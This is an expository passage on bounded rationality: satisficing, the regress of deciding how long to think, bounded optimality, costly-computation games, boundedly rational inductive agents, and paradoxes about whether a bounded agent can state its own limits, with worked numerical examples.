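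The agent's forecasts are limited by its record. An agent that has never taken a certain kind of action must guess its value from other actions that may not resemble it, and an agent whose record contains no disasters has little basis for predicting one. The agent's past results also come from earlier versions of itself. If it has just received a processor ten times faster, it has to extrapolate from its results with the slower one, and no theorem guarantees that the trend will continue.

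## Rational choice when thinking is limited

An agent that has described its world as well as it can must still decide when to stop thinking and act. Standard theories of choice don't cover this decision because they assume that thinking takes no time or effort.

### Satisficing and the cost of thought

Herbert Simon's alternative was satisficing, which means taking the first option you find that meets a preset aspiration level. Suppose a woman is selling her car. She gets one offer a day, equally likely to be any amount up to \$10,000, and each day costs her \$200. If she accepts the first offer above \$5,000, then on average she waits two days, sells for \$7,500 and keeps \$7,100 after costs.

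The rule is easy to follow, but it doesn't specify the level. If she holds out for \$9,500, on average she waits 20 days and keeps only \$5,750. The best level is \$8,000. One offer in five exceeds it, by \$1,000 on average, so the expected gain from waiting another day equals the \$200 cost, and she keeps \$8,000 on average. But to find this level, she has to know the distribution of offers and solve an equation. Stuart Russell and Devika Subramanian acknowledge in *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents* that researchers found optimal aspiration levels for certain problems, but say Simon's work produced no general method for designing a bounded agent.

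In 1971 the statistician I. J. Good distinguished ordinary maximisation of expected utility, which he called type I rationality, from type II, which also takes into account the time and effort that deliberation takes. A type II chess player examines another line of play only if the expected improvement in its move is worth the time. Rational inattention involves a similar trade-off, but it concerns acquiring information about the world rather than working out what the agent's information implies.

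### The regress objection

An agent has to think to decide whether another minute of thought is worthwhile. It could then ask how long to spend on that decision, and so on without end. *How to Decide How to Decide How to* (Lipman, 1991) begins with Savage's worry about this problem. He wondered whether his theory could account for the time and effort that thinking takes, or whether the attempt would lead to paradox.

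Conlisk (1996), in *Why Bounded Rationality?*, writes the regress as a sequence of problems, $P, F(P), F^2(P), \ldots$ Problem $P$ is to find the best decision $X$. Problem $F(P)$ is to find the best amount of effort $T$ to spend on $P$, when each unit of effort costs $C$. If $X(T)$ is the decision the agent reaches after effort $T$, and $\Pi$ is its payoff, the agent should choose $T$ to maximise

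$$\mathbb{E}\big[\Pi(X(T))\big]-CT.$$

Suppose a rule of thumb earns \$100 less on average than the perfect decision, each hour of thought halves the expected loss, and an hour costs \$10.

| Hours of thought | Expected loss from a poor decision | Cost of thinking | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | \$100.00 | \$0 | \$100.00 |
| 1 | \$50.00 | \$10 | \$60.00 |
| 2 | \$25.00 | \$20 | \$45.00 |
| 3 | \$12.50 | \$30 | \$42.50 |
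| 4 | \$6.25 | \$40 | \$46.25 |

Three hours is best, but if the agent spends an hour working out this table, its total cost rises to \$52.50, and it would have done better to guess that two hours was about right. Problem $F^2(P)$ is to decide whether to work out the table.

Economists who model the effort of thinking about a problem $P$ usually assume that the agent perfectly solves $F(P)$, the larger problem that takes this effort into account. William Baumol and Richard Quandt called this "optimal imperfection" in 1964. Conlisk asks why an agent that can't solve $P$ should be able to solve $F(P)$, which is often harder. One possible answer is that an agent that faces many similar problems may gradually learn how much thought to give them. Conlisk considers this defence delicate because the problems must stay hard enough to need thought, the best amount of thought must be the same each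 time, and the agent must settle on that amount.

His practical advice is to model $P$ and $F(P)$ and ignore the rest. He admits that this moves the regress up one level and then cuts it off. This is reasonable for an economist, because a model that includes some of the effort of thinking is usually better than one that includes none. But it doesn't show that the agent does a rational amount of thinking. In *Does Optimization Imply Rationality?*, Mongin goes further and uses the regress to question whether optimising makes an agent rational.

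### Lipman's fixed point

Lipman tries to complete the regress instead of cutting it off. In his example, an agent chooses between \$100 and a prize worth nothing if a certain 500-digit number is prime and \$200 if it isn't. The agent can see the number, so in principle it has all the information it needs. But until it does the calculation, it treats both "prime" and "not prime" as possible, even though one of them is a logical contradiction. Thinking consists of ruling out such impossible cases.

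At the lowest level, the agent's options are the two prizes. The next level adds ways of thinking before choosing, such as testing the number on a calculator. The agent may not know whether its calculator can handle 500 digits, so a further level adds ways to find out, such as buying a book of algorithms. Lipman asks whether any set of options is complete, meaning that it includes every way of resolving the agent's uncertainty about those options. If $U(O)$ is the uncertainty about a set of options $O$, and $D$ gives the options for resolving it, a complete set is a fixed point, $O = D(U(O))$.

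Combining all the finite levels generally isn't enough. A procedure that performs one calculation from the first level, then one from the second, and so on, belongs to no finite level. Lipman therefore adds infinite levels, numbered with ordinals, and proves that the set of options eventually stops growing. His proof requires a limit, possibly infinite, on how many aspects of the agent's uncertainty a single calculation can depend on. Without such a limit, there would be a separate calculation for every set of possible states. Every set has more subsets than members, so there would always be too few states to represent all the agent's uncertainty about its options.

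Once the set is complete, Lipman assumes that the agent takes whichever option looks best to it. Comparing the options doesn't restart the regress, because every way of thinking harder about the comparison is already an option. He also stresses that the modeller builds the levels, so the agent never has to work through them.

Lipman's theorem stops the regress only for the modeller, who can consistently describe an agent with limited thinking as choosing what seems best to it. To predict what the agent will do, the modeller also needs to know how good every option at every level seems to the agent, and Lipman allows these perceptions to be completely wrong. An agent can't use the theorem to work out how long to think. Conlisk also doubts that the limit of such a sequence of levels would correspond to any problem a real decision-maker faces.

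The regress threatens the claim that an agent has thought for the right length of time, but it doesn't prevent the agent from acting. The robot on the eight-cell track, for example, never considers how long to think, because its program determines when it moves. *Two paradoxes of bounded rationality* describes two common responses to the regress. One is to weaken the standards of rational choice, and the other is to judge an action by the deliberation that led to it. The second response still requires a standard for judging the deliberation.

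### Bounded optimality

Russell and Subramanian set a standard of rationality for agents with limited time to think by evaluating whole programs. A perfectly rational agent chooses each action with the best possible function of everything it has observed. On a real machine, usually no program can compute this function in time. A chess program could in principle find the best move by searching the game to the end, but Russell and Subramanian estimate that this might take $10^{50}$ times too long.

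They therefore choose only among programs that the machine can run. Let $M$ be the machine, $\mathcal{L}_M$ the set of programs it can run, $\mathbf{E}$ the environments the agent may face, with their probabilities, and $V(l, M, \mathbf{E})$ the expected utility of what happens when $M$ runs program $l$. A bounded-optimal agent runs

$$l_{\text{opt}}=\arg\max_{l\in\mathcal{L}_M}V(l,M,\mathbf{E}).$$

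A computer with eight megabytes of memory can hold $2^{2^{26}}$ different programs. At least one of them has the best expected results in tournament chess, even if nobody knows which, and such a program is called bounded-optimal. It may deliberate badly on a particular move, as long as no other program does better overall. Good's type II rationality, as Russell and Subramanian interpret it, is stricter because it requires the best course of deliberation for each separate decision, and finding that course may take more computing than the decision itself.

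In their worked example, an agent has three rules for choosing an action. Rule $r_1$ takes 2 seconds and gives an action worth 0.2, $r_2$ takes 5 seconds and gives 0.5, and $r_3$ takes 7 seconds and gives 0.7. A program is a list of rules to run in order. The deadline is equally likely to come at any moment in the first 10 seconds. When it comes, the agent takes the best action it has found so far, or gets nothing if it has found none.

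| Program | Rules finish after | Expected value |
|---|---|---|
| $r_1$ | 2 seconds | 0.16 |
| $r_2$ | 5 seconds | 0.25 |
| $r_3$ | 7 seconds | 0.21 |
| $r_1$, then $r_2$ | 2 and 7 seconds | 0.25 |
| $r_1$, then $r_3$ | 2 and 9 seconds | 0.21 |

If the agent runs $r_1$ and then $r_2$, the deadline comes between 2 and 7 seconds half the time, which earns 0.2, and after 7 seconds three times in ten, which earns 0.5. The expected value is $0.5\times0.2+0.3\times0.5=0.25$. This program and $r_2$ alone tie for the highest value. $r_3$ gives the best answers but does worse because it too often fails to finish before the deadline. If the agent knew it had 8 seconds, the best program would be $r_3$ alone.

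Russell and Subramanian applied the same method to a simulated machine that sorts letters by postcode as they arrive at irregular intervals. It could choose from 40 neural networks, and the slower ones were more accurate. At the best arrival rate, about six letters a minute, a well-chosen sequence of networks performed about 7 per cent better than the best single network, with no extra hardware.

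Exact bounded optimality depends on small details of the machine. Russell and Subramanian therefore define a looser version that ignores constant factors in speed, as the theory of algorithms does. Let $V^*(l,M,n,\mathbf{E})$ be the worst result of program $l$ in any environment of complexity $n$, and let $kM$ be a machine $k$ times as fast as $M$. Program $l$ is asymptotically bounded-optimal if there are constants $k$ and $n_0$ such that, for every program $l'$ and every $n>n_0$,

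$$V^*(l,kM,n,\mathbf{E})\ \ge\ V^*(l',M,n,\mathbf{E}).$$

In other words, a machine $k$ times as fast would make up for any weakness in the program, at least in sufficiently complex environments. This version lets a designer build one program for many kinds of deadline. It runs the best program for a 1-second deadline, then the best for 2 seconds, then for 4, and so on. In the three-rule example, it runs nothing, then $r_1$, then $r_1$ again, then $r_3$. On the original machine its expected value is only 0.16. On a machine four times as fast, $r_1$ first finishes after half a second and $r_3$ after 2.75 seconds. At any deadline, the program then does at least as well as $r_1$ followed by $r_2$ does on the original machine, and its expected value is about 0.55.

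The agent runs its list of rules and solves none of these optimisation problems itself. The designer has to know how good each rule is, how long it takes and when deadlines are likely to come. Learning can supply part of this knowledge. If each learned rule is within 0.01 of the best possible rule with the same running time, and each estimate of a rule's quality is within 0.005 of the truth, the resulting program is within 0.02 of the optimum. But the learning algorithm in this result also runs outside the agent.

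Bounded optimality therefore moves the regress from the agent to the designer, as Orseau and Ring's model does. This helps in practice because the designer can work before any deadline applies and spread the effort over millions of decisions. But the designer is also bounded and still has to decide how long to look for a better program.

### Games with costly computation

Joseph Halpern and Rafael Pass extended the choice of programs to games in 2008. Each player chooses a program, and the player's utility depends on both the outcome of the game and the program's complexity, such as its running time or memory use. Under bounded optimality, the agent has a fixed machine and can use it as much as it likes. In Halpern and Pass's model, computation lowers utility, so a player may prefer a simpler program even if its machine could run one that plays better. In an equilibrium, no player can increase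 its utility by switching programs, after accounting for the change in complexity.

Penalizing players for the computation they use can eliminate an equilibrium. Normally, two players of rock-paper-scissors are in equilibrium if each plays every move with probability 1/3. Suppose that a program that tosses coins carries a slightly larger penalty than one that always makes the same move. Against an opponent who plays at random, "always rock" wins just as often and has a smaller penalty, so the player switches to it. The opponent then does best by always playing paper, the first player switches to scissors, and they never reach a stable pair of programs.

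A penalty for computation can also make cooperation stable. In a prisoner's dilemma with a known number of rounds, defecting is better in the last round. Knowing this, each player has no reason to cooperate in the round before, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round. Suppose each player uses tit-for-tat, which cooperates at first and then copies the other player's last move. The best reply is to cooperate until the last round and then defect, but this requires a program that counts rounds. With Critch's payoffs, defecting in the last round gains 1 point. If there are 100 rounds and each point loses 5 per cent of its value every round, that gain is worth about 0.006 points at the start. If the penalty for counting is larger than this, and programs as simple as tit-for-tat have no penalty, neither player gains by switching.

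A fixed limit on memory can have a similar effect. Russell and Subramanian cite Abraham Neyman's theorem that a mostly cooperative equilibrium exists when the players are finite automata whose number of states is less than exponential in the number of rounds. In Halpern and Pass's model, running a program can lower a player's utility but choosing one doesn't, which leaves open how much thought to give that choice.

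### Bounded inductive rationality

In *A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality* (Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer, 2023), the agent must learn which methods of choosing to trust. It faces an endless series of decisions, each with a finite number of options. At step $t$ it chooses an option, estimates its reward as $e_t$, and then receives a reward $r_t$, with both numbers between 0 and 1. The theory doesn't assign rewards to the options the agent didn't choose.

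The agent also considers a list of hypotheses, which may include every program that runs within some time limit. At each step, a hypothesis outputs a recommended option and a promised reward $h_t$. The agent rejects the hypothesis at that step if $h_t$ is higher than the agent's own estimate. To test a hypothesis, the agent takes the recommended option and counts the result for or against the hypothesis.

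Oesterheld and colleagues impose two requirements. The agent must not systematically overestimate its rewards, so its average overestimate must have a long-run limit of zero or less:

$$\limsup_{T\to\infty}\ \frac1T\sum_{t=1}^{T}(e_t-r_t)\le 0.$$

The agent must also keep testing any hypothesis that keeps promising more than the agent expects. A hypothesis's record is the sum of $r_t-h_t$ over all its tests so far. If the agent rejects a hypothesis infinitely often, that hypothesis's record at those steps must fall without limit. An agent that meets both requirements is a boundedly rational inductive agent, or BRIA.

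Either requirement is trivial to meet alone. An agent that always estimates 0 never overestimates, whatever it chooses, and one that always estimates 1 never has to test a hypothesis because it never rejects any. Together, the requirements mean that the agent must match any promise that reliably comes true, and must then earn what it has estimated.

Suppose the agent can take a sure 0.6 or bet on the $10^{100}$th binary digit of π, which pays 1 if the digit is 1 and nothing if it is 0. As in Savage's example, Bayesian decision theory requires the agent to calculate the digit, which is probably infeasible. It seems obvious that an agent that can't predict the digit should take the 0.6. A BRIA learns to do so if it faces this choice repeatedly, with a more remote digit each time.

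One hypothesis recommends the sure reward of 0.6 and predicts 0.6. This prediction is always correct, so the hypothesis's record stays at zero, and the agent can reject it only finitely many times. From some point on, the agent must therefore estimate at least 0.6. Since it may not overestimate, it must also receive at least 0.6 on average. The bets yield only 0.5 on average, so the agent must take the sure reward almost every time. A hypothesis that recommends the bet and predicts 0.9 loses about 0.4 per test, so after 100 tests its record is around −40 and the agent has good grounds for rejecting it.

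If the sure reward were only 0.4, a hypothesis that recommends the bet and promises 0.49 would gain about 0.01 per test. The agent would have to match it and similar hypotheses that promise 0.499 and so on, so it would learn to bet. All these results assume that nothing within the agent's computing limits can predict the digits that come up in its tests. If someone found a fast way to calculate the digits, a program that used it could promise 1 whenever the digit was 1, and the agent would have to learn to follow that program.

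The promises prevent a mistake that the agent could make if it just repeated whichever policy had earned the highest average reward in its tests. Suppose one policy always takes the best option, but the agent happens to test it mainly when all the options are poor. Another policy often takes a worse option, but the agent tests it when the options are good. The worse policy then has the higher average. A BRIA compares each result with what the hypothesis promised for that decision, so a sound policy can promise little when the options are poor and still keep a good record.

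Oesterheld and colleagues construct a BRIA with an auction. At each step, every hypothesis bids the reward it promises, up to the money it has. The agent follows the highest bidder and uses the bid as its estimate. The winner pays its bid and receives the reward, so a hypothesis that promises too much runs out of money. Each hypothesis also gets a small allowance at every step, which adds up to an unlimited amount over time, so even a hypothesis with a bad record eventually gets another test. The total allowance across all hypotheses limits how much the agent can overestimate in total, and its average per step shrinks towards zero.

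A diagonal argument shows that the agent needs slightly more computing time than its hypotheses. If it had only as much time as they do, one hypothesis could calculate the agent's choice, recommend a different option and promise a reward of 1. The agent would keep rejecting this hypothesis without ever testing it.

The auction avoids the regress because it chooses which hypothesis to test by a simple rule, and nobody has to show that the resulting order is the best possible. Russell and Subramanian's designer has to find the best program for one machine and set of tasks, whereas a BRIA's designer can use the same auction for any series of decisions. But the BRIA may behave badly for a long time before it learns.

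### The Simplified Adversarial Offer

Oesterheld and colleagues also apply the theory to the Simplified Adversarial Offer, a two-option problem that defeats a logically omniscient agent. Option $a_0$ always pays 1/2. Option $a_1$ pays 1 if the agent's program chooses $a_0$ on this problem, and 0 otherwise.

Suppose the agent is deterministic, works out every consequence of what it knows and takes the better option. If it is going to choose $a_0$, it knows this, so it knows that $a_1$ is worth 1 and chooses $a_1$ instead. If it is going to choose $a_1$, it knows that $a_1$ is worth 0 and chooses $a_0$. Either way, it does the opposite of what it knows it will do, so no such agent can exist.

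A BRIA that faces the offer repeatedly learns to take $a_0$, which always pays 1/2. A hypothesis that recommends $a_0$ and promises 1/2 is always accurate, so the agent must eventually estimate at least 1/2 and earn at least 1/2 on average. Since it gets 0 whenever it takes $a_1$, it must take $a_0$ in all but a vanishing fraction of rounds. A hypothesis that recommends $a_1$ and promises 1 falls short by 1 on every test.

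The contradiction disappears because the agent never has to assign a value to $a_1$ in a round where it takes $a_0$. If the agent is judged by what $a_1$ would have earned, which is twice as much every time, its regret is half a point per round. No deterministic agent can avoid such regret on this problem. An agent that chooses at random can avoid it if the offer depends on the agent's probabilities or on a separate run of its program, and not on the outcome of its random choice.

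Oesterheld and colleagues don't want to require agents to minimise regret, because doing so can mean earning less. In one of their examples, the rewards depend on the probability $p$ that the agent chooses option A. Option A pays $1/4+p/2$, and option B pays $p/4$ more than A. An agent that always chooses A earns 0.75 but has a regret of 0.25, because B would have paid 1.00. An agent that always chooses B has no regret but earns only 0.25. Causal decision theorists would recommend B, since it pays more than A whenever $p>0$. BRIAs generally side with evidential decision theory in such cases.

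The same feature lets two BRIAs cooperate in a prisoner's dilemma, even though each tries to maximise only its reward in the current round. They can come arbitrarily close to any pattern of play that gives each player more than it could guarantee for itself with a fixed move. These patterns include constant cooperation and defection in nearly every round. The theory doesn't determine which one they will settle on.

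### Long-run guarantees and immediate rewards

The theory doesn't tell an agent how to bet on a single mathematical question, such as Goldbach's conjecture, and Oesterheld and colleagues argue that no theory could give general advice of that kind. A BRIA can be wrong for any finite number of rounds, for example when betting on digits of π, and still meet the definition. The same is true of a logical inductor, which partly inspired the BRIA.

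Larger allowances in the auction speed up learning but also let the agent overestimate more. In the paper's example, hypothesis number $i$ receives an allowance of $1/(n i^2)$ at step $n$, which limits total overestimation to only about 24 points over a million steps. But suppose the first hypothesis on the list reliably earns 0.6 and the tenth would reliably earn 0.9. The tenth can't win an auction until it has saved more than 0.6, which takes about $10^{26}$ steps. With an allowance of $1/(\sqrt{n}\,i^2)$, the tenth would save enough in fewer than 1,000 steps, but the million-step limit on overestimation would rise to about 3,300 points.

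A BRIA also considers only the immediate reward. Suppose a robot with a charged battery can either earn 0.5 and stay charged, or earn 0.6 by draining the battery and then only 0.1 the next day. A hypothesis that recommends draining the battery on each charged day and predicts a reward of 0.6 is always accurate, so the robot learns to follow it. The robot then earns an average of 0.35 a day, when it could have earned 0.5. The theory also requires endless testing, which is dangerous if a single test could destroy the agent.

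The auction keeps adding hypotheses, so a BRIA needs more and more memory. It is bounded only in the computing time it uses at each step.

### The dispute over unbounded ideals

Most work on rational choice still starts from an agent with no limits, partly because such models are easier to analyse. Economists can prove theorems about markets in equilibrium without first describing how each trader thinks. The models can also predict behaviour well when people have had enough practice. Conlisk reports auction experiments in which inexperienced bidders consistently bid too much, but stopped doing so after many auctions with the same design. He cites many other experiments in which practice and incentives reduced errors without removing them.

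An ideal also provides a standard for judging decisions. Conlisk's calculation of how long to think measures the agent's loss against the perfect decision, so it requires a definition of that decision even if the agent will never reach it. In chess, a move is a mistake if it turns a won position into a drawn one under perfect play, even if nobody could have known this at the time.

Some ideals can also guide a design because a program can approximate them. A chess program comes closer to perfect play by searching deeper, and a program with unlimited time can approximate the oracle answers that reflective AIXI needs. A bounded agent can also learn to match an ideal that is feasible for it. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that a BRIA does at least as well in the long run as the lottery with the highest expected reward, if the BRIA can calculate the lotteries' expected rewards quickly enough.

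Russell and Subramanian doubt that designers looking for the best program under real limits should generally start from a simple program that would eventually find the right action, though they admit that they haven't proved this. Their three-rule example gives some support, since the rule with the best answers loses to a faster one, but it doesn't show that the best program looks nothing like the ideal one. Strong chess programs have mostly been shortened versions of a full search, which favours starting from the ideal, though nobody knows how close any of them is to the best program its machine could run.

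The objection is more serious when no agent could meet the ideal, however powerful its computer. In the Simplified Adversarial Offer, extra computing power can't help a deterministic agent that must know the value of both options and take the better one. We can repair this ideal by letting the agent randomise. If the offer depends on a separate run of the agent's program, and each run chooses $a_0$ with probability 1/2, both options are worth 1/2 and the agent can know this without contradiction. Reflective oracles also randomise, but this solution requires a source of randomness that the rest of the world can't predict.

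*Asymptotically Optimal Agents* (Lattimore and Hutter, 2011) proves that no agent can make the gap between its expected future reward and the best possible shrink to zero in every computable environment. An agent that stops exploring may miss a better option that appears later, while one that keeps exploring loses reward whenever it finds nothing. A weaker standard requires the gap to shrink to zero only on average over time. For some ways of discounting later rewards, there are agents that meet this standard, but they are uncomputable.

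## Can a bounded agent state its own limits?

Lattimore and Hutter's theorem applies to every possible agent, but the two people who proved it had finite memory and limited time. People with the same constraints proved most of the known limits on agents. One objection is that if every agent is bounded, so is anyone who makes that claim, and it is unclear how a bounded agent could justify a claim about every possible agent.

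Some writers do make claims this broad. McGinn, in *Cognitive Closure Generalized*, calls it a law of nature that every organism capable of cognition has a horizon it cannot reach beyond. The objection to such claims has four premises:

1. "Every agent is bounded" is about all agents, and it implies that something lies beyond each agent's limit.
2. To justify a claim about all members of a class, one must be able to survey the whole class.
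3. To justify the claim that a limit exists, one must be able to think about what lies beyond it.
4. A bounded agent can't survey all agents or think about what lies beyond its own limit.

If all four are true, no bounded agent can justify the claim that every agent is bounded. The claim could still be true, but any agent able to justify it would be unbounded, which would make the claim false.

### Paradoxes at the limits of thought

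Premise 3 comes from Ludwig Wittgenstein, who remarked that to draw a limit to thought, we would have to find both sides of it thinkable (quoted in Garfield and Priest, 2003, *Nāgārjuna and the Limits of Thought*). Wittgenstein tried to draw the limit in language instead, and ended by calling his own propositions nonsensical. Bertrand Russell had a similar problem when he tried to avoid certain paradoxes by ruling out claims about all objects, because his rule is itself a claim about all objects.

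Graham Priest finds a common structure in these cases. An operation is applied to a totality and produces an object. One argument, which he calls Transcendence, shows that the object lies outside the totality, and another, which he calls Closure, shows that it lies inside. For example, one such operation takes a set of ordinals and returns the first ordinal greater than all of them. Applied to the totality of ordinals, it returns an ordinal greater than every ordinal, which both is and isn't in the totality. Priest concludes that such limits really are contradictory. He argues that this best explains why attempts to remove the contradiction so often reproduce it elsewhere. The view that some contradictions are true is called dialetheism. *At the Limits of Thought* argues that even on this view, some limit phenomena can't be contradictory, because that would lead to absurdity.

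Proofs of the limits on bounded agents use a similar operation. Given a program that lists computable sequences of bits, we can flip the first bit of the first sequence, the second bit of the second, and so on. The flipped bits form a computable sequence that isn't on the list. If a program could list all computable sequences, this would produce a contradiction, but no program can. The sequence we get by flipping bits in a list that no program can produce needn't be computable. Transcendence then holds, but Closure fails.

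The contradiction returns if we leave the word "description" vague. The phrase "the first string that no program of a million bits or fewer can print" picks out exactly one string in about 70 characters. If any phrase that picks out a string counts as a description, this one is a short description of a string that is supposed to have none. There is no conflict if a description must be a program that prints the string, because the phrase doesn't provide a way to find it. Priest's pattern is therefore a good reason to distrust claims about the limits of thought in general, but it doesn't undermine a limit whose terms have exact definitions of this kind.

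### Speaking about everything

Premise 2 is related to a dispute over whether anyone can speak about absolutely everything. Russo's *Absolute Generality as a Higher-Order Identity* calls the two sides absolutists and relativists. Absolutists can point to the claim that absolutely everything is identical to itself. *Sets, properties, and unrestricted quantification* (2006) observes that people seem to understand this claim without any restriction.

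Relativists often start from Russell's paradox. There can't be a set of all sets that don't contain themselves, because it would contain itself if and only if it didn't. Relativists reply that such a set does exist, in a wider sense of "exists" than the one we started with. That wider sense leads to a new paradox and a still wider sense, so "everything" never has a final range.

The relativist claim that no use of "every" is absolutely general is hard to state without refuting it. Santos (2010) reports that David Lewis, Vann McGee and Timothy Williamson all argued that it defeats itself. If the word "no" in the claim has a limited range, an absolutely general use of "every" might lie outside that range. If its range is unlimited, the claim seems to be an example of the generality it denies. Some relativists say instead that, however widely we generalise, we could always generalise more widely.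 Russo argues that this version has the same problem, and he proposes a way of generalising that doesn't use words like "every" or "no". He proves that the resulting form of relativism is consistent.

The claim that every agent is bounded doesn't depend on how this dispute ends. As Russo points out, a relativist can still speak about all members of a fixed range, such as all donkeys. The definition of a bounded agent also fixes a range, because it covers only finite sets of states with an update rule and a policy.

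### Proving a limit without crossing it

A proof about a whole class can start from a property its members share, without examining each member. For example, counting states proves that an agent with $n$ internal states can't tell apart all the conditions of a world with more than $n$ conditions, but it doesn't show which ones the agent confuses. An agent with a megabyte of memory could follow this proof for a grid of a trillion cells, although it couldn't store most of the grid's configurations.

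To apply the proof to itself, the agent needs to know an upper limit on its own number of states, which its designer might supply, and that the world can be in more states than that. A single coin outside the agent is enough, provided it can land either way whatever state the agent is in, because the agent and coin together then have twice as many states as the agent alone. If someone has secretly added memory to the agent, its conclusion about its own size is wrong, but the theorem is still correct.

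The theorem is mathematical, but the claim that every actual agent is bounded is empirical. That claim depends on physical premises, such as a finite supply of energy, and new evidence could count against it. The same is true of McGinn's law. Each claim needs evidence that its premises hold throughout its range, but covering many cases does not make either claim unbounded.

A reasoner can even prove a limit on its own proofs. Peano arithmetic proves that if it is consistent, it can't prove its own consistency. By Gödel's theorem, it can't prove the "if" part, and Löb's theorem extends this restriction to other claims about its own reliability. But the conditional is still a correct and useful statement of the system's limit, so premises 2 and 3 are false as general rules.

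### Fitch's argument

Premise 3 does hold for particular truths. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Fitch's Paradox of Knowability* (2002) sets out a proof that Frederic Fitch published in 1963. An anonymous referee, identified in 2005 as the logician Alonzo Church, had sent it to him in 1945. Philosophers usually use the proof against the view that every truth is knowable, because it shows that this view implies that every truth is already known.

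Let $Kp$ mean that the agent now knows $p$, and suppose it knows that $p$ is true and that it doesn't know $p$. Then

$$K(p\wedge\neg Kp)\ \Rightarrow\ Kp\wedge K\neg Kp\ \Rightarrow\ Kp\wedge\neg Kp.$$

The first step holds because anyone who knows that two things are both true knows each of them. The second holds because whatever is known is true, so $K\neg Kp$ implies $\neg Kp$. The result is a contradiction, so the agent can never know a statement of this form.

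The robot on the eight-cell track shows how little this rules out. Suppose it hasn't moved yet and its sensor reads "left", so it could be in any of cells 1 to 4. It can't know "I am in cell 3 and I don't know it", or the same statement about any of the other three cells. But it does know that one of these four statements is true. A bystander who sees the robot in cell 3 can know which one, and a robot with enough memory could later know that it had been in cell 3 without knowing it.

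An agent can know that there are truths it doesn't know. It can name a question it can't answer, such as whether Goldbach's conjecture is true, but it can't give the true answer and add that it doesn't know that answer. Models of awareness of unawareness make a similar distinction for concepts the agent lacks.

The encyclopedia describes several attempts to block Fitch's reasoning. Some philosophers deny that knowing two things together means knowing each, but other versions of the proof don't need that step. Intuitionistic logic, which doesn't allow us to infer $p$ from "not not $p$", blocks only the final inference that every truth is known, and the contradiction above still follows. Jc Beall rejects more of the argument, citing the sentence "this sentence is unknown" as evidence that some statements are both known and unknown. His reply, like Priest's account of limits, requires accepting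 true contradictions.

### The preface paradox

An author who has checked every sentence of her book may still write in the preface that it surely contains mistakes. She believes each sentence but also believes that they aren't all true. The logician David Makinson described this as the preface paradox in 1965.

Suppose an agent makes 100 independent claims and gives each a probability of 99 per cent. The probability that all of them are true is $0.99^{100}\approx0.37$.

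| Number of false claims | Probability |
|---|---|
| none | 37% |
| one | 37% |
| two | 18% |
| three or more | 8% |

The agent should stand by each claim and still assign a 63 per cent probability to at least one being false. These figures are consistent. The paradox arises only if we treat belief as all or nothing and require the agent to believe that all its beliefs are true. To be 99 per cent sure of the whole list, the agent would have to be about 99.99 per cent sure of each claim.

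If an agent makes 100 claims, each with a 99 per cent chance of being true, then on average one is false, whether or not the errors are independent. But the chance that the whole list is true depends heavily on how the errors are related. If all the claims are true or false together, that chance is 99 per cent. If no two can be false at once, it is zero, because the 1 per cent chances then add up to certainty that one of them is false. The agent should therefore be more cautious about promising a perfect list than about reporting its error rate.

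The error rate is uncertain too. If someone has checked 1,000 of the agent's past claims and found ten errors, the true rate could plausibly be from 0.5 to 1.8 per cent. The chance that the next 100 independent claims are all true is then between about 16 and 61 per cent. This range assumes that the new claims resemble the old ones.

The agent's warning can also lead to a contradiction if it applies to itself. Suppose the agent adds the claim "At least one claim on this list is false" to its list. If the other 100 claims are all true, the new claim is true if and only if it is false. The agent avoids this by saying that at least one of the first 100 claims is probably false. It can't say which one, since it would withdraw any claim it knew to be false.

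### Resource, precision and hypotheses

An agent that refuses to make unbounded claims has to state what its claims depend on. It may have to name the resource it used (such as memory or time), the precision of the result, and the set of hypotheses it considered.

| Unbounded claim | Limited claim | What the limited claim names |
|---|---|---|
| "I have considered every possibility." | "I have tested the program from all eight starting cells." | the hypotheses |
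| "My model is exact." | "My model predicts the temperature to within half a degree." | the precision |
| "I know what I will decide." | "After ten seconds of search, this move looks best." | the resource |

A statement about a limit can take the same form. Legg proved that a predictor that learns every computable sequence of complexity up to $n$ must be more than $n-c$ bits long. Here the resource is program length, the constant $c$ gives the precision, and the hypotheses are these sequences.

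A qualification is useful if it helps someone decide when to rely on a claim. The robot's owner can learn from "I tested all eight starting cells" that she needs to test again if she lengthens the track. "This is true as far as a finite agent can tell" doesn't help her, because the agent could add it to any claim, whether proved or guessed, so it gives no information about any particular one.

An agent that says "if the true world is one of these eight cases, the program works" doesn't need to keep adding qualifications, even though it could be wrong about which hypotheses it considered. The claim already includes its condition, and the agent can allow for a possible mistake in reaching it by giving the claim a probability slightly below 1.

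An agent's limits also do not justify withholding claims that it has good grounds for. A program that has searched the whole of noughts and crosses should state without reservation that perfect play leads to a draw. Whether an agent should make an uncertain claim depends on the penalty for error. Suppose it has 100 claims, each 99 per cent likely to be true, and that a true claim earns 1 point while a false one loses 10. Each claim is worth $0.99-0.10=0.89$ points on average, so the agent can expect to gain about 89 points by making all of them, even though at least one is probably false. Staying silent would gain nothing, and would be the better choice only if a false claim lost more than 99 points.

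### Impossibility claims about AI

The same test applies to claims that AI can never do something. In their survey of impossibility results, Brcic and Yampolskiy warn that some of these results have implicit assumptions that restrict their use. In their table, they list the claim that AI decisions are unexplainable as unproven, and note that it treats an explanation as a proof. They describe a result on the uncontrollability of AI as not rigorous and as holding "under degenerate conditions".

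The no-free-lunch theorems show how much can depend on the set of hypotheses. According to these theorems, all learning algorithms perform equally well when every problem is equally likely. Suppose an agent has seen two zeros and has to predict the next bit. If all sequences are equally likely, predicting 0 and predicting 1 each succeed half the time. In a world where bits usually repeat, predicting 0 does better. The theorems are correct, but they allow one algorithm to be better than another in an actual world.

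In a preprint of December 2025, Ganguly (2025), in *Dual Computational Horizons*, argues that an agent can't work out how far ahead it can predict. He starts from chaotic systems, in which small errors grow exponentially. If the initial error is $\epsilon$, the growth rate is $\lambda$ and the largest acceptable error is $\delta$, predictions remain acceptable until about

$$T(\epsilon)=\frac1\lambda\log\frac{\delta}{C\epsilon},$$

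where $C$ is a constant. With $\lambda=1$ per day, $C=1$ and an initial error a thousandth of the acceptable one, this is 6.9 days. Measuring a thousand times more precisely adds only another 6.9 days.

This formula is standard, and Ganguly claims no new results about chaos or incompleteness. His new claim is that a consistent reasoning system can't compute its own horizon for arbitrary chaotic environments. His proof sketch relies on the halting problem, which is to determine whether a program ever stops, but he doesn't show how computing the horizon would solve it. By his inequality, no prediction stays acceptable beyond $T(\epsilon)$, so an agent that knows the constants has only finitely many time steps to check. The number of time steps alone therefore doesn't make the horizon uncomputable.

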